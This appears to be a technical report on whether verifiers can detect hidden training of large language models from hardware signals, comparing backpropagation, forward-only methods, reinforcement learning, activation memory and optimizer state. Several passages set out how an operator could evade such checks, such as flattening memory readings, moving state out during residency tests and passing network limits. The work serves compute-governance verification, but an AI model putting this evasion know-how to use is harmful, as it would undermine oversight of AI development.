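Evolution strategies try many directions before each update. The operator draws N random directions, runs a shifted copy of the model for each and scores the results. The update is

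new θ = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁u₁ + Z₂u₂ + … + Z_N u_N)

where α is a learning rate and Z is each copy's score relative to the others. The score can be anything, such as whether the answer to a maths problem was right, so the method can replace ordinary reinforcement learning.

Evolution strategies used to be very slow for large models because the chip had to fetch or generate a full set of changes for every copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each change from two narrow matrices, as LoRA does, so all the copies can share the original weights. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights, and brought it to as much as 91% of the speed of plain inference.

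### Why the estimate gets noisier in larger models

Let *g* be the true gradient of a model with *d* weights. For a small ε, the slope *c* is the sum of g_i × u_i over all the weights. The estimate for weight *j* is *c* × u_j, which comes to

g_j × u_j² + u_j × (the sum of g_i × u_i over every other weight)

The first term averages g_j over many random draws, and the second averages zero. The estimate is therefore right on average, but every other weight in the model adds noise to it. If the operator averages N directions, the expected squared error is

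(d + 1)/N × |g|²

where |g| is the length of the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derive this for a single layer and show that EGGROLL's simplified changes add only 0.098% to the error in a layer 4,096 wide. Such a layer has about 16.8 million weights, so it takes about 16.8 million directions to bring the error down to the size of the gradient itself.

Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, measured the cosine of the angle between single-direction gradient estimates and the exact gradient. A cosine of 1 would mean that the two point the same way. Their measurements matched the theoretical average size of √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of weights being trained. This is about 0.0009 for LoRA fine-tuning of 790,000 weights and 0.00004 for pretraining all 350 million weights of the same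 model.

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) calculate in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that the computation for each step of zero-order training grows with the square of the model's size. This is because keeping the relative error constant requires a number of directions proportional to the number of weights, and each forward pass also takes more computation in a larger model. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the computation per step by a hundred, compared with ten for backpropagation.

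Better estimators can reduce this problem. *GRZO* (2026), for example, gets a separate effective direction from each example in a batch without extra forward passes. This divides the variance by the number of examples, but the variance still depends on model size.

Fine-tuning billions of weights with a few dozen directions works, though by this reasoning it should fail too. Malladi and colleagues attribute its success to a suitable prompt and to the earlier pretraining, which a model starting from random weights lacks. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) offer a related explanation for evolution strategies. Most directions in a pretrained model barely affect the task, so noise can move the weights along them without much harm, while progress accumulates in the few directions that matter.

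### Fine-tuning results

Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO performed comparably to backpropagation on several tasks while using as little as one-twelfth of the memory and, in their implementation, as little as half the GPU-hours. *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) compares MeZO with a variant on a model with 66 billion weights. Accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative rose from 57.5% without fine-tuning to 92.0% with MeZO and 92.5% with the variant.

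The harder comparison is with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights in models with up to 8 billion weights, using 30 directions per update. They mainly tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which both use backpropagation.

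Others have not reproduced that lead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, and the two methods used a similar number of updates on most tasks. The margin was usually 4 points or less, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how well the GRPO baseline performed. With the same 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown, GRPO reached 14.8% in Qiu and colleagues' experiments and 56.4% in Abdi and colleagues'.

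Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks and found that evolution strategies matched GRPO or did slightly better. Sarkar and colleagues ran EGGROLL and GRPO on Countdown with the same hardware and time, and a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. They also trained a 14-billion-weight model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. They had no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory.

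Kaya and Hashemi's improved version of EGGROLL needs one forward evaluation per direction instead of two. A 14-billion-weight model trained with it for about 29 hours on two H100s scored 52.8% on 500 competition problems, compared with 44.7% for the original EGGROLL. Kaya and Hashemi did not compare their version with backpropagation.

Together these results suggest that an operator doing this kind of fine-tuning would need little extra computing time to avoid the backward pass, but the model may lose some of its earlier abilities. After Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn with evolution strategies, its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, compared with 78.3% after training with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a drop of about 10% on a test of earlier abilities, and the decline continued after the model had stopped improving at the new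 task.

### Pretraining results

Ma and colleagues tried to pretrain a model with 355 million weights using a method like MeZO. The model's loss stalled near 8.5, while a version of Adam brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. At a loss of 8.5, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4,900 equally likely tokens, compared with about 20 at a loss of 3.0.

Smaller models do better. Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to pretrain a six-layer model, with each layer 256 numbers wide, to predict text one character at a time. With about a million directions per update, it reached 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a model of similar dimensions but a different design trained by backpropagation. But the evolution strategy took around 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the backpropagation run used a plain optimizer instead of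 Adam.

Chaubard and colleagues reduced the noise by splitting a model into parts that learn separately from different data. With 8.44 million weights and about 150 GPU-hours, a two-part model reached a loss of 1.76 per byte, compared with at least 2.00 for undivided models also trained without a full backward pass. Because the parts train separately, they cannot learn a shared representation of language. The researchers tested no larger models at this budget.

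Shavit's example of a training run of about 10^25 operations would take at least 1.2 days on 100,000 H100s with backpropagation. If it needed 180 times as much compute, it would take about seven months on the same hardware. The real factor would probably be far higher, because a model worth training at that scale is thousands of times larger than the one Sarkar and colleagues pretrained, and the noise grows with model size.

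Faster software is unlikely to close the gap, because little overhead is left to remove. Li and Ding (2026) report in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* that a complete fine-tuning step on a 14-billion-weight model takes only 1.16% longer than the same amount of inference. Forward-only pretraining would need a way to learn much more from each forward pass. Until someone finds one, a verifier can reasonably treat the backward pass as a necessary signature of pretraining a large model.

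That holds for a training run as a whole, but not for every machine that contributes to it. Ma and colleagues kept backpropagation on one training machine and used forward passes elsewhere to estimate how sharply the loss curves, which helps the optimizer choose the size of each weight update. A 770-million-weight model reached a target loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5. The method normally takes 1,024 extra forward evaluations per step, so it saves time by using much more hardware. The researchers emulated the extra machines on one eight-GPU server and assumed that moving data between machines would not be the main bottleneck. The training machine would have to send out the current weights at every step and receive a set of numbers as large as the gradient. A limit on network capacity between sites would make that difficult.

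### Reinforcement learning is mostly generation

Ordinary reinforcement learning still uses a backward pass, but most of its time goes to other work. In *Jet-RL*'s (2026) breakdown, generating the answers is decode, evaluating them with other models resembles prefill, and only the final phase runs a backward pass.

Published measurements vary with the length of the answers:

- *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half the time for a model with 1.5 billion weights on four GPUs.
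- *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for generation, 7% for scoring and 22% for updates on a task where another language model graded the answers.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a maths model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%.

These are shares of time, and the shares of arithmetic are very different. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, so if training uses every generated token once, it accounts for three-quarters of the operations. Generation still takes longer because decoding spends most of its time waiting for memory.

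If a verifier took brief samples at random, only about one in five would therefore fall within the update, on *RollPacker*'s figures, and fewer than one in twenty would when answers are very long. Dilution normally requires extra time or chips, but here it requires neither, because the surrounding inference is part of the training. The updates can also be far apart. According to *SortedRL* (2026), a single round of generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights. A detector that looks for the roughly one-second cycle of pretraining would find nothing during that time.

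Chips that finish their answers early sit idle if the update can't begin until the longest answer is done. A verifier might learn to recognise that pattern, but it results from an engineering choice. *ReFlow* (2026) describes how recent systems increasingly generate answers and update the model in parallel on separate machines, with the updates using answers from slightly older versions of the model. The generating machines then never run a backward pass. The main physical difference between them and machines that serve customers is that they need new weights from the updating machines.

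### Synthetic data for a later run

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps changing, so the operator has to keep generating new answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which use a fixed set of data. But a model can also generate that fixed set. For example, an operator might have a large model produce worked solutions to maths problems, discard the wrong ones and train a smaller model on the rest months later.

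Generating training data can take more computation than training on it. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4×10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens. Training a model with 8 billion weights on all of them takes about 4.8×10^22, roughly a third as many. If the operator kept only one token in ten for training, generation would take about 30 times as many operations as training. In either case, a cap that counted only the operations in the final training run would miss most of the computation.

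This kind of generation leaves a verifier even less to find than reinforcement learning does. The large model's weights never change, and the operator can store the data before moving it to another site. The operator may not have decided to train on the text when the model wrote it, since answers written for customers can become training data later. Rules on synthetic data would therefore have to rely on records of what the operator generated and what it later trained on.

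### Which signs survive

| Work | Backward arithmetic | Activations stored for a backward pass | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with backpropagation | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| MeZO and evolution strategies | No | No | Yes |
| Forward gradients | No, but extra arithmetic in the forward pass | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, updating machines | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, generating machines | No | No | New weights arrive from elsewhere |
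| Generating synthetic data | No | No | Only in the model trained later |

Training without a backward pass also needs much less memory. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) estimate that training a 30-billion-weight model takes about 600 gigabytes with Adam and about 60 gigabytes with forward passes alone.

Every method that trains a model changes its weights, but the change may be hard to see while it happens. In Li and Ding's tests on a 14-billion-weight model, a standard zeroth-order program moved about 1,093 gigabytes per step to shift and update the weights, while their own program moved 1.35 gigabytes. A verifier would have a better chance of detecting the change with trustworthy copies of the weights from before and after. Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies changed the weights about 90 to 100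 times as much in total as GRPO did, and noticeably altered at least 96% of them, compared with about 12% for GRPO.

A verifier can therefore use the backward pass as evidence that a rule against pretraining new models has been broken, provided it covers every site where the run might take place. But the absence of a backward pass does not prove compliance with a rule against any further training of existing models. That rule would work better if it defined training by its result, a model with new weights, and the verifier checked that the model in use is still the declared one. Recomputing a sample of outputs would help with declared work, because forward-only training has to run altered versions of the model.

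Limits on network capacity also work less well against evolution strategies. Scher and Thiergart's proposal would give each group of chips a connection too slow to carry gradients. In EGGROLL, the machines share only the score of each altered copy of the model and reconstruct the random changes from known seeds. One of Sarkar and colleagues' EGGROLL experiments trained a 7-billion-weight model with 8,192 parallel generations. At four bytes each, 8,192 scores take about 33 kilobytes, while a gradient at two bytes per weight takes 14 gigabytes. A connection that can carry customers' questions and answers could easily carry the scores, so network limits would do more to prevent pretraining than fine-tuning.

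## Stored activations compared with key-value caches

Training by backpropagation stores activations in a chip's memory, while generating text stores a key-value cache. Both grow with the number of tokens. In a typical large model, the activations take about 68 times as much memory per token as the cache, but an operator can make the two nearly equal by accepting roughly 30% to 50% more computing time. A monitor that measures only total memory use can therefore seldom distinguish stored activations from a key-value cache.

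### What the chip stores for each token

The backward pass reuses the inputs of every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, and those of the functions between the multiplications. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, counted the bytes for one layer of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. They assumed 16-bit values, which take two bytes each. If h is the width of the model (how many values represent each token between layers), the count comes to 34h bytes per token:

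| Stored for the backward pass | Bytes per token |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalisation steps | 4h |
| Input to attention, and its queries, keys and values | 8h |
| Output of attention, before the final projection | 2h |
| Three sets of values in the feed-forward part | 18h |
| Two dropout masks | 2h |

Storing the results of attention's comparisons between tokens takes another 5as bytes per token in each layer, where a is the number of attention heads and s is the length of the text in tokens. With 64 heads and 8,192 tokens, that is 2.6 MB per token per layer, more than nine times the other stored activations for a model 8,192 wide. Current programs avoid nearly all of this storage with memory-efficient attention, which computes the comparisons in small blocks and repeats them in the backward pass.

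The count describes a design from 2022. Many current models omit dropout (switching off random values during training), share keys and values between heads, and use a different feed-forward part. For a common version of this newer design, with a feed-forward part 3.5h wide, the same method gives about 33.5h, so the estimate barely changes. Mixture-of-experts models can store more. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists activations that add up to 59h for a layer that sends each token through five experts.

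A key-value cache needs far less. For each token, each layer adds

2 × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

where the 2 stands for one set of keys and one of values. A training run stores these same keys and values among its activations. The difference in size comes from everything else in the table, which an inference program can discard as soon as the next operation has used it.

Take a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit values:

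Activations: 34 × 8,192 × 80 = 22.3 MB per token

Cache: 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 80 = 0.33 MB per token

An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the activations of about 3,600 tokens or the key-value cache of about 244,000, if it held nothing else. Much of the gap exists because attention heads share keys and values. If each of the 64 heads had its own, the cache would take 2.6 MB per token, and the ratio of activations to cache per token would fall from 68 to 8.5.

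Operators normally spread a model of this size over several chips. If the chips split every layer, each can hold an equal share of the activations. Giving each chip a few whole layers saves less memory, as Korthikanti and colleagues explain. The chip with the first layers has to start several microbatches (the small batches whose gradients are accumulated) before the first one returns for its backward pass. That chip therefore stores as much as if it held all 80 layers for one microbatch.

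### Lifetime and order of access

The chip writes activations from the first layer to the last and uses them from the last to the first, so the first layer's activations stay in memory longest, but still only briefly. Tao and colleagues trained an eight-layer mixture-of-experts model on four of Nvidia's B300 chips, and each microbatch took about 295 milliseconds from start to finish. Each chip held 62 GiB of weights, gradients and optimizer state between steps (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes) and 103 GiB in total at the peak. The memory that training needed therefore rose and fell by about 41 GiB roughly three times a second.

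A key-value cache grows more slowly than stored activations and lasts longer. Each decode step adds one token's keys and values for every user, then reads the whole cache. In the 80-layer example, a 100,000-token conversation has a 33-gigabyte cache, which an H100 would take about 10 milliseconds to read. The chip reads an entry from the start of a 1,000-token answer about 1,000 times, but it typically reads an activation only a few times before discarding it. The cache lasts until the answer is finished, which can take minutes for long reasoning, or longer if the server keeps it for the user's next message.

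A monitor that recorded which parts of memory the chip read, and when, could probably separate these patterns easily. The usual memory counter gives only a total, which can hide the training cycle because training programs often keep memory reserved after they finish with it, so they can reuse it quickly. From outside the program, this reserved memory looks like constant use. In a separate test by Tao and colleagues, the program had reserved 121.4 GiB, although its data never took up more than 93.1 GiB. Even a counter that tracked the data itself would need to take frequent readings, because one reading a second would miss most of a cycle that repeats three times a second.

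### The price of storing fewer activations

Recomputation, also called activation checkpointing, is the most common way to save this memory. The chip keeps only the input to each layer, which takes 2h bytes per token, and runs the layer forward again just before its backward pass. This adds one forward pass to the step, or about a third more arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30% to 40% more time. In the newer benchmark by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every layer cut the activations from 40.8 to 14.7 GiB and lowered throughput by 21%, so an operator would need 1.27 times the chips or time. Peak memory fell by only a quarter because the weights, gradients and optimizer state did not shrink. Recomputing a mixture-of-experts layer can also require sending its tokens to the experts a second time, as it did in this benchmark, and this increases the traffic between chips, which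 a verifier might also be watching.

An operator that needs only part of the memory saving can recompute less and lose less time. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (January 2026) gives an example. The developers of the A.X K1 language model recomputed only the parts of each layer that took the most memory, because full recomputation had slowed their early experiments by several tens of percent.

Reversible layers avoid storing even the input to each layer. In one version by Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, each layer computes

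xₙ₊₁ = xₙ₋₁ + s × f(xₙ)

where xₙ holds the values for every token at layer n, f is the usual attention and feed-forward computation, and s is a small fixed number. Rearranging the formula gives xₙ₋₁ = xₙ₊₁ − s × f(xₙ). The backward pass can therefore start from the last two sets of values and recover the earlier ones as it goes. The chip needs the same amount of activation memory whether the model has 10 layers or 100.

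Gal and colleagues put the extra computation from reversible layers at 30% to 50%. On an 80-gigabyte H100, the largest batch that fitted rose from 26 to 257. Larger batches can use a chip more efficiently, and in a narrow 96-layer model this doubled throughput despite the extra computation. An operator short of memory may therefore have an honest reason to choose reversible layers.

Reversibility changes the model itself, so it might also limit what the model can learn. The available evidence is reassuring but comes from small models. Gal and colleagues trained a reversible model with 772 million weights, and it reached a lower validation loss than an ordinary model of the same size (2.62 compared with 2.70). At 124 million weights, the ordinary model was very slightly better. They also converted an existing model with 1.7 billion weights into a reversible one, and its score on a general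 knowledge test fell from 50.4% to 49.0%.

Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, took the method much further and trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 119 billion weights on a single eight-GPU machine. That run also relied on LoRA-style low-rank adapters for the experts, and Shravan had no non-reversible model of the same size for comparison. In a smaller test with about 2 billion weights, reversibility raised the feasible batch size from 8 to 32 on 40-gigabyte chips. On 80-gigabyte chips, the non-reversible version also fitted a batch of 32 and ran faster than the reversible one. The overhead of reversible layers in a frontier pretraining run is still uncertain, mainly because nobody has published a matched comparison near that scale.

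Offloading moves activations to host memory, which belongs to the server's ordinary processor, and brings them back for the backward pass. The link to host memory is often too slow to keep up. Tao and colleagues estimated that one layer of their model produced 3.96 gigabytes of activations in 10.3 milliseconds, or 384 gigabytes per second, while the link could carry 63 gigabytes per second. At that speed, an operator could move only about a sixth of the activations without slowing training.

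If the chip also recomputes activations, it has to move only the input to each layer. In the same benchmark, that comes to about 13 gigabytes per second, well within the link's capacity. *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes combining offloading with recomputation as a way to move most of the memory burden to the host. *SlideDP* (2026), a fine-tuning system that combines them, needed 51% to 59% less GPU memory for a 14-billion-weight model than ZeRO-Offload, an established offloading program, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

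Better planning and faster links also help. *HyperOffload* (2026) schedules transfers before the run starts, and reports cutting peak activation memory by tens of percent without changing the time per step. *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* tested offloading on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, whose link between processor and GPU is much faster than usual. With a 32-billion-weight model, throughput stayed about the same when the transfers ran alongside the computation. With a 7-billion-weight model, offloading changed the GPU's average power by less than 1%, so average power measured at the cable would probably not reveal it. Offloading would show up as traffic on the link to the host, but inference servers also use that link, for instance to set aside the caches of users who have paused.

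The table applies these methods to the 80-layer example. The training figures include one layer's full activations, about 0.28 MB per token, because the chip needs them while it works on that layer.

| What the GPU holds | Memory per token | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 22.3 MB | None |
| Layer inputs, with full recomputation | 1.6 MB | About 27% to 40% |
| Reversible layers | 0.31 MB | About 30% to 50% |
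| Recomputation, with layer inputs in host memory | 0.28 MB | At least that of recomputation |
| Cache with 8 key-value heads | 0.33 MB | Not applicable |
| Cache with 64 key-value heads | 2.6 MB | Not applicable |

These estimates cover only the layers. The forward pass ends by scoring every token in the vocabulary, and with a vocabulary of 51,200 those scores add about 0.2 MB per training token unless the program processes them in portions. Even so, a training run that recomputes everything can store less per token than the cache of a model whose attention heads each have their own keys and values.

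The extra times probably overstate how much hiding would slow training, because honest operators already use many of these methods. According to a technical report quoted in the notes page *Kimi K2.5*, the developers of that trillion-parameter model recomputed some activations, stored others in 8 bits and moved the rest to host memory. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) explains that a mixture makes sense because recomputation tends to suit operations limited by memory access, such as normalisation, while offloading tends to suit those that keep the arithmetic units busy. An operator that already trains this way is not slowed further, and a verifier has no reason to find these methods suspicious.

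### Inference that breaks the pattern

Very long prompts can make a cache as large as the activations of a training run. The AI model Kimi K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, according to its model card on Hugging Face. In the 80-layer example, a cache of that length would take 344 gigabytes, as much as the stored activations of about 15,400 training tokens. Kimi K3 needs less memory than its context length suggests, because only 24 of its 93 layers use the kind of attention that keeps a growing cache. For the other layers, the server holds a state of fixed size for each request, according to an LMSYS (2026) post on serving the model. Memory use therefore depends on the number of requests as well as the number of tokens, and a verifier would need to know the model's design to interpret the total.

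The speed of growth may be more revealing than the size. Prefill and the forward pass of training do about the same arithmetic for each token, so at the same computing speed the stored activations grow 68 times as fast as the cache. Eight H100s running a 70-billion-weight model with the dimensions of the example at 40% of their rated speed would process about 23,000 tokens a second. Each second, they would add 7.5 gigabytes of cache during prefill or about 510 gigabytes of activations during the forward pass of training. Reversible layers would remove most of this difference.

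Inference can also produce the fall in memory that follows. On a machine that runs only prefill, the key-value cache grows while the chips process a prompt and is cleared once the machine has sent it to another machine for decoding. A series of similar prompts could make memory use rise and fall regularly, much as a series of microbatches does in training.

Shared prompts weaken the link between tokens and memory. If 100 users ask about the same 10,000-token document, storing a separate copy of its cache for each user would take 328 gigabytes, while one shared copy takes 3.3 gigabytes. A verifier that predicted memory use from the declared number of tokens would overestimate it by a factor of 100, unless the operator also declared what the users shared. The server may also keep the shared copy after all the users have left, in case someone else asks about the document.

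Compressing the cache widens the gap per token but may leave the total unchanged. Storing keys and values in 8 bits halves the cache in the example to 0.16 MB per token, but an operator will usually use the freed memory for more users or longer conversations. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a page for a compressed version of the model, offers an 8-bit cache for this reason and notes that switching to 16 bits shortens the context the server can accept.

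The same server software can set its maximum context length based on how much memory is free when it starts. Inference servers commonly reserve most of a chip's free memory at startup and then divide it among requests, so total memory use stays flat whether the server has one user or a hundred. A training program can also reserve memory in advance, as one of Rahman and Tajdari's evasion programs did, so a flat, nearly full memory reading could come from either training or inference.

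### What the total can establish

Low memory use is more informative than high use, provided the verifier can trust the reading. Suppose the chips running the 80-layer model have only 10 gigabytes free in total for activations. A program that stored every activation could train on about 450 tokens at a time. Full recomputation would raise that to about 6,300, and reversible layers to about 32,000. None of these limits rules out training, because gradient accumulation can build a batch of any size from small microbatches. Very small microbatches do slow training, since the chip has to fetch the weights again for each one. Tao and colleagues also point out that very small microbatches leave each expert in a mixture-of-experts model with too few tokens to run efficiently.

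A rapid swing of tens of gigabytes in memory use is evidence of a backward pass if the verifier can exclude prefill machines and other programs that repeatedly fill and clear memory. The absence of a swing proves very little, because the chip could be decoding, the program could have reserved its memory in advance, or the counter could have been too slow to record a swing.

The total is more useful if the operator also declares the model's design, the length of each conversation and any shared prompts, because the verifier can then calculate how much cache the server should hold. Any hidden activations would have to fit in the remaining memory. But the verifier would also have to establish that reserved memory is really empty, which the counter cannot show. One possible check is the residency test by Monfared and colleagues, in which the chip must process a set of data so quickly that the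 data has to be in its own memory. If the verifier's data filled the space that the operator had declared empty, nothing else could occupy it during the test.

An operator could respond by pausing the training and moving its data elsewhere until the test was over. Activations would be the easiest to remove, because the chip discards them at the end of every microbatch anyway. Gradients and optimizer state are harder to remove, because training has to keep them longer and using a smaller microbatch does not shrink them.

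## Memory for gradients and optimizer state

Training a model with Adam usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, eight times the 2 bytes needed to run it. But an operator can spread this data thinly over many chips, and newer optimizers store much less of it.

### What Adam stores

The gradient from a single batch is noisy, and some weights have much larger gradients than others. Adam handles both problems by keeping two running averages for every weight. If g is the latest gradient, the averages m and v become

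new m = β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

new v = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

where β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers a little below 1. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is

new weight = old weight − η × m / √v

Averaging smooths out the noise between batches. Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes, so a weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as far as one whose gradient is always 1. Both averages depend on earlier gradients, so the chips must keep them between training steps.

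Most programs also keep a 32-bit copy of each weight. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit weights, which are too coarse to record small changes. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Rounding would erase an update of 0.0001, so after a thousand such updates a weight of 1 would still be 1 instead of 1.1. The program therefore adds each update to the 32-bit copy and makes new 16-bit weights from it.

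Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up these items, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Model with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of the gradient (m) | 4 | 280 GB |
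| Average of the squared gradient (v) | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Inference needs only the weights in the first row and the key-value cache. Two H100s could hold the 140 GB of weights, while the full 1,120 GB would fill 14 H100s before the operator stored any activations.

### Spreading the state over many chips

In the simplest kind of parallel training, every chip holds all 16 bytes for every weight. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed this duplication by making each of N chips responsible for updating only 1/N of the weights. A chip then needs only its own share of the optimizer state. The program can go further and divide the gradients and the 16-bit weights too:

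| Divided among the chips | Bytes per weight on each chip | 70 billion weights, 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Optimizer state | 4 + 12/N | 281 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 141 GB |
| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 16/N | 1.1 GB |

Dividing the optimizer state and gradients across accelerators adds no network traffic, and dividing the weights as well adds about 50%. Operators already accept this extra traffic to train models that would not otherwise fit in memory, so it hardly counts as overhead from hiding the training.

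The 1.1 GB is about 1.4% of an H100's memory. Each chip also has to fetch the full weights of the layer it is working on, about 1.75 GB at a time in a model with 80 equal layers, but it can discard them afterwards.

Across the whole system, 1,120 GB is clearly too much for one copy of a 70-billion-weight model. To use this fact, a verifier would have to add up the contents of every chip and know that together they hold only one copy, whereas an inference site normally holds many. If 1,024 H100s served the model with four chips to a copy, each chip would hold 35 GB of weights, about 32 times its share of the training state. The serving software would then fill most of the remaining memory with key-value caches, so total memory use could be higher for inference than for training.

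A test of what each chip holds would need to account for nearly all of its memory, since the whole training state could fit in 2% of the memory on every chip. Spreading the state across chips also makes it quick to move. At 63 GB per second, the speed of the link to host memory in Tao and colleagues' benchmark, a chip could move out its 1.1 GB share of the state in about 17 milliseconds.

An operator could instead keep the optimizer state in host memory permanently. Rajbhandari and colleagues noted that transfers to and from the host could take up to half the training time in earlier systems. The traffic is much lighter with 1,024 chips, because each chip handles only about 68 million weights. Sending out 16-bit gradients and receiving new 16-bit weights would take about 4 milliseconds per step, plus the time the ordinary processor needs for the update.

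### Optimizers that store less

Developers have commercial reasons to shrink the optimizer state. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, notes that the freed memory can be used for a larger model or longer texts on the same hardware. Several of the methods below are in common use, so finding one is not evidence of evasion.

The simplest change is to use **fewer bits per number**. Storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits shrinks them to about a quarter of the size, according to *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025). *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combines 8-bit averages with 16-bit gradients and replaces the 32-bit weight copy with an 8-bit correction to the 16-bit weight. Together, these changes reduce the 16 bytes to 7.

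This had almost no effect on quality. A model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.265, compared with 3.263 for ordinary Adam. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned the same way, scored 75.0% on a maths test instead of 75.1%, within the variation between runs. Peak memory fell from 175 to 113 GiB, and the optimizer update was slightly faster.

Going down to 4 bits is riskier because if rounding turns a small v into zero, the next update divides by almost zero and can be enormous. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rounding in Preconditioner Space*, changed the rounding rule to make this unlikely, and closed up to 70% of the gap in loss between an earlier 4-bit method and 32-bit Adam. In a model with 834 million weights, one version's final loss was only 0.014 above that of 32-bit Adam. At 2.7 billion weights, a version that had been stable in smaller models became badly unstable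 late in training. The researchers traced the failure to rounding in the last layer and fixed it by rounding that layer's average up or down at random.

**Summaries of the averages** take less space than one number per weight. Adafactor, an older optimizer, stores one number for each row and one for each column of a weight grid, and uses them to estimate v. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Rajbhandari and colleagues cautioned that coarser statistics might weaken the guarantee that training converges.

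GaLore compresses both of Adam's averages by projecting each layer's gradient onto a smaller grid, running Adam there and expanding the result to update all the original weights. With a rank of 1,024, the two averages and the projection take 12.6 million numbers for the same grid of weights, compared with 33.6 million for standard Adam. GaLore chooses a new projection every few hundred steps, so the updates can eventually change the weights in any direction.

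*GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method to train a 7-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens. The training run was slightly behind one using 8-bit Adam for the first 150 billion tokens but finished about level. Choosing a new projection originally took up to 20 minutes, which would have added about 13 days to the whole run at one new projection every 500 steps. A method 15 times faster cuts this to about 21 hours.

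The saving can be hard to see in a chip's total memory use. When Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on two GPUs, GaLore cut memory use on each from 77.6 to 72.8 GB, because the weights and activations still took up most of it.

**Muon** keeps Adam's average of the gradient but drops v, which saves 4 bytes per weight on the usual budget. It adjusts each layer's averaged gradient as a whole so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all trained with Muon, so a verifier can no longer assume that a leading model needs both of Adam's averages.

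*DMuon* (2026) describes software that keeps Muon's average time per step within 2% of that of AdamW, the usual version of Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites a finding that Muon is about twice as efficient as Adam in pretraining. An operator who switches from Adam to Muon may therefore save both memory and computing time.

Some pretraining runs need **almost no optimizer state**. Plain gradient descent stores no running averages, but it failed to train even a 130-million-weight language model properly in *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper's optimizer, SCALE, modifies plain gradient descent by rescaling each column of the gradient to the same length and keeping a running average of the gradient for the last layer only.

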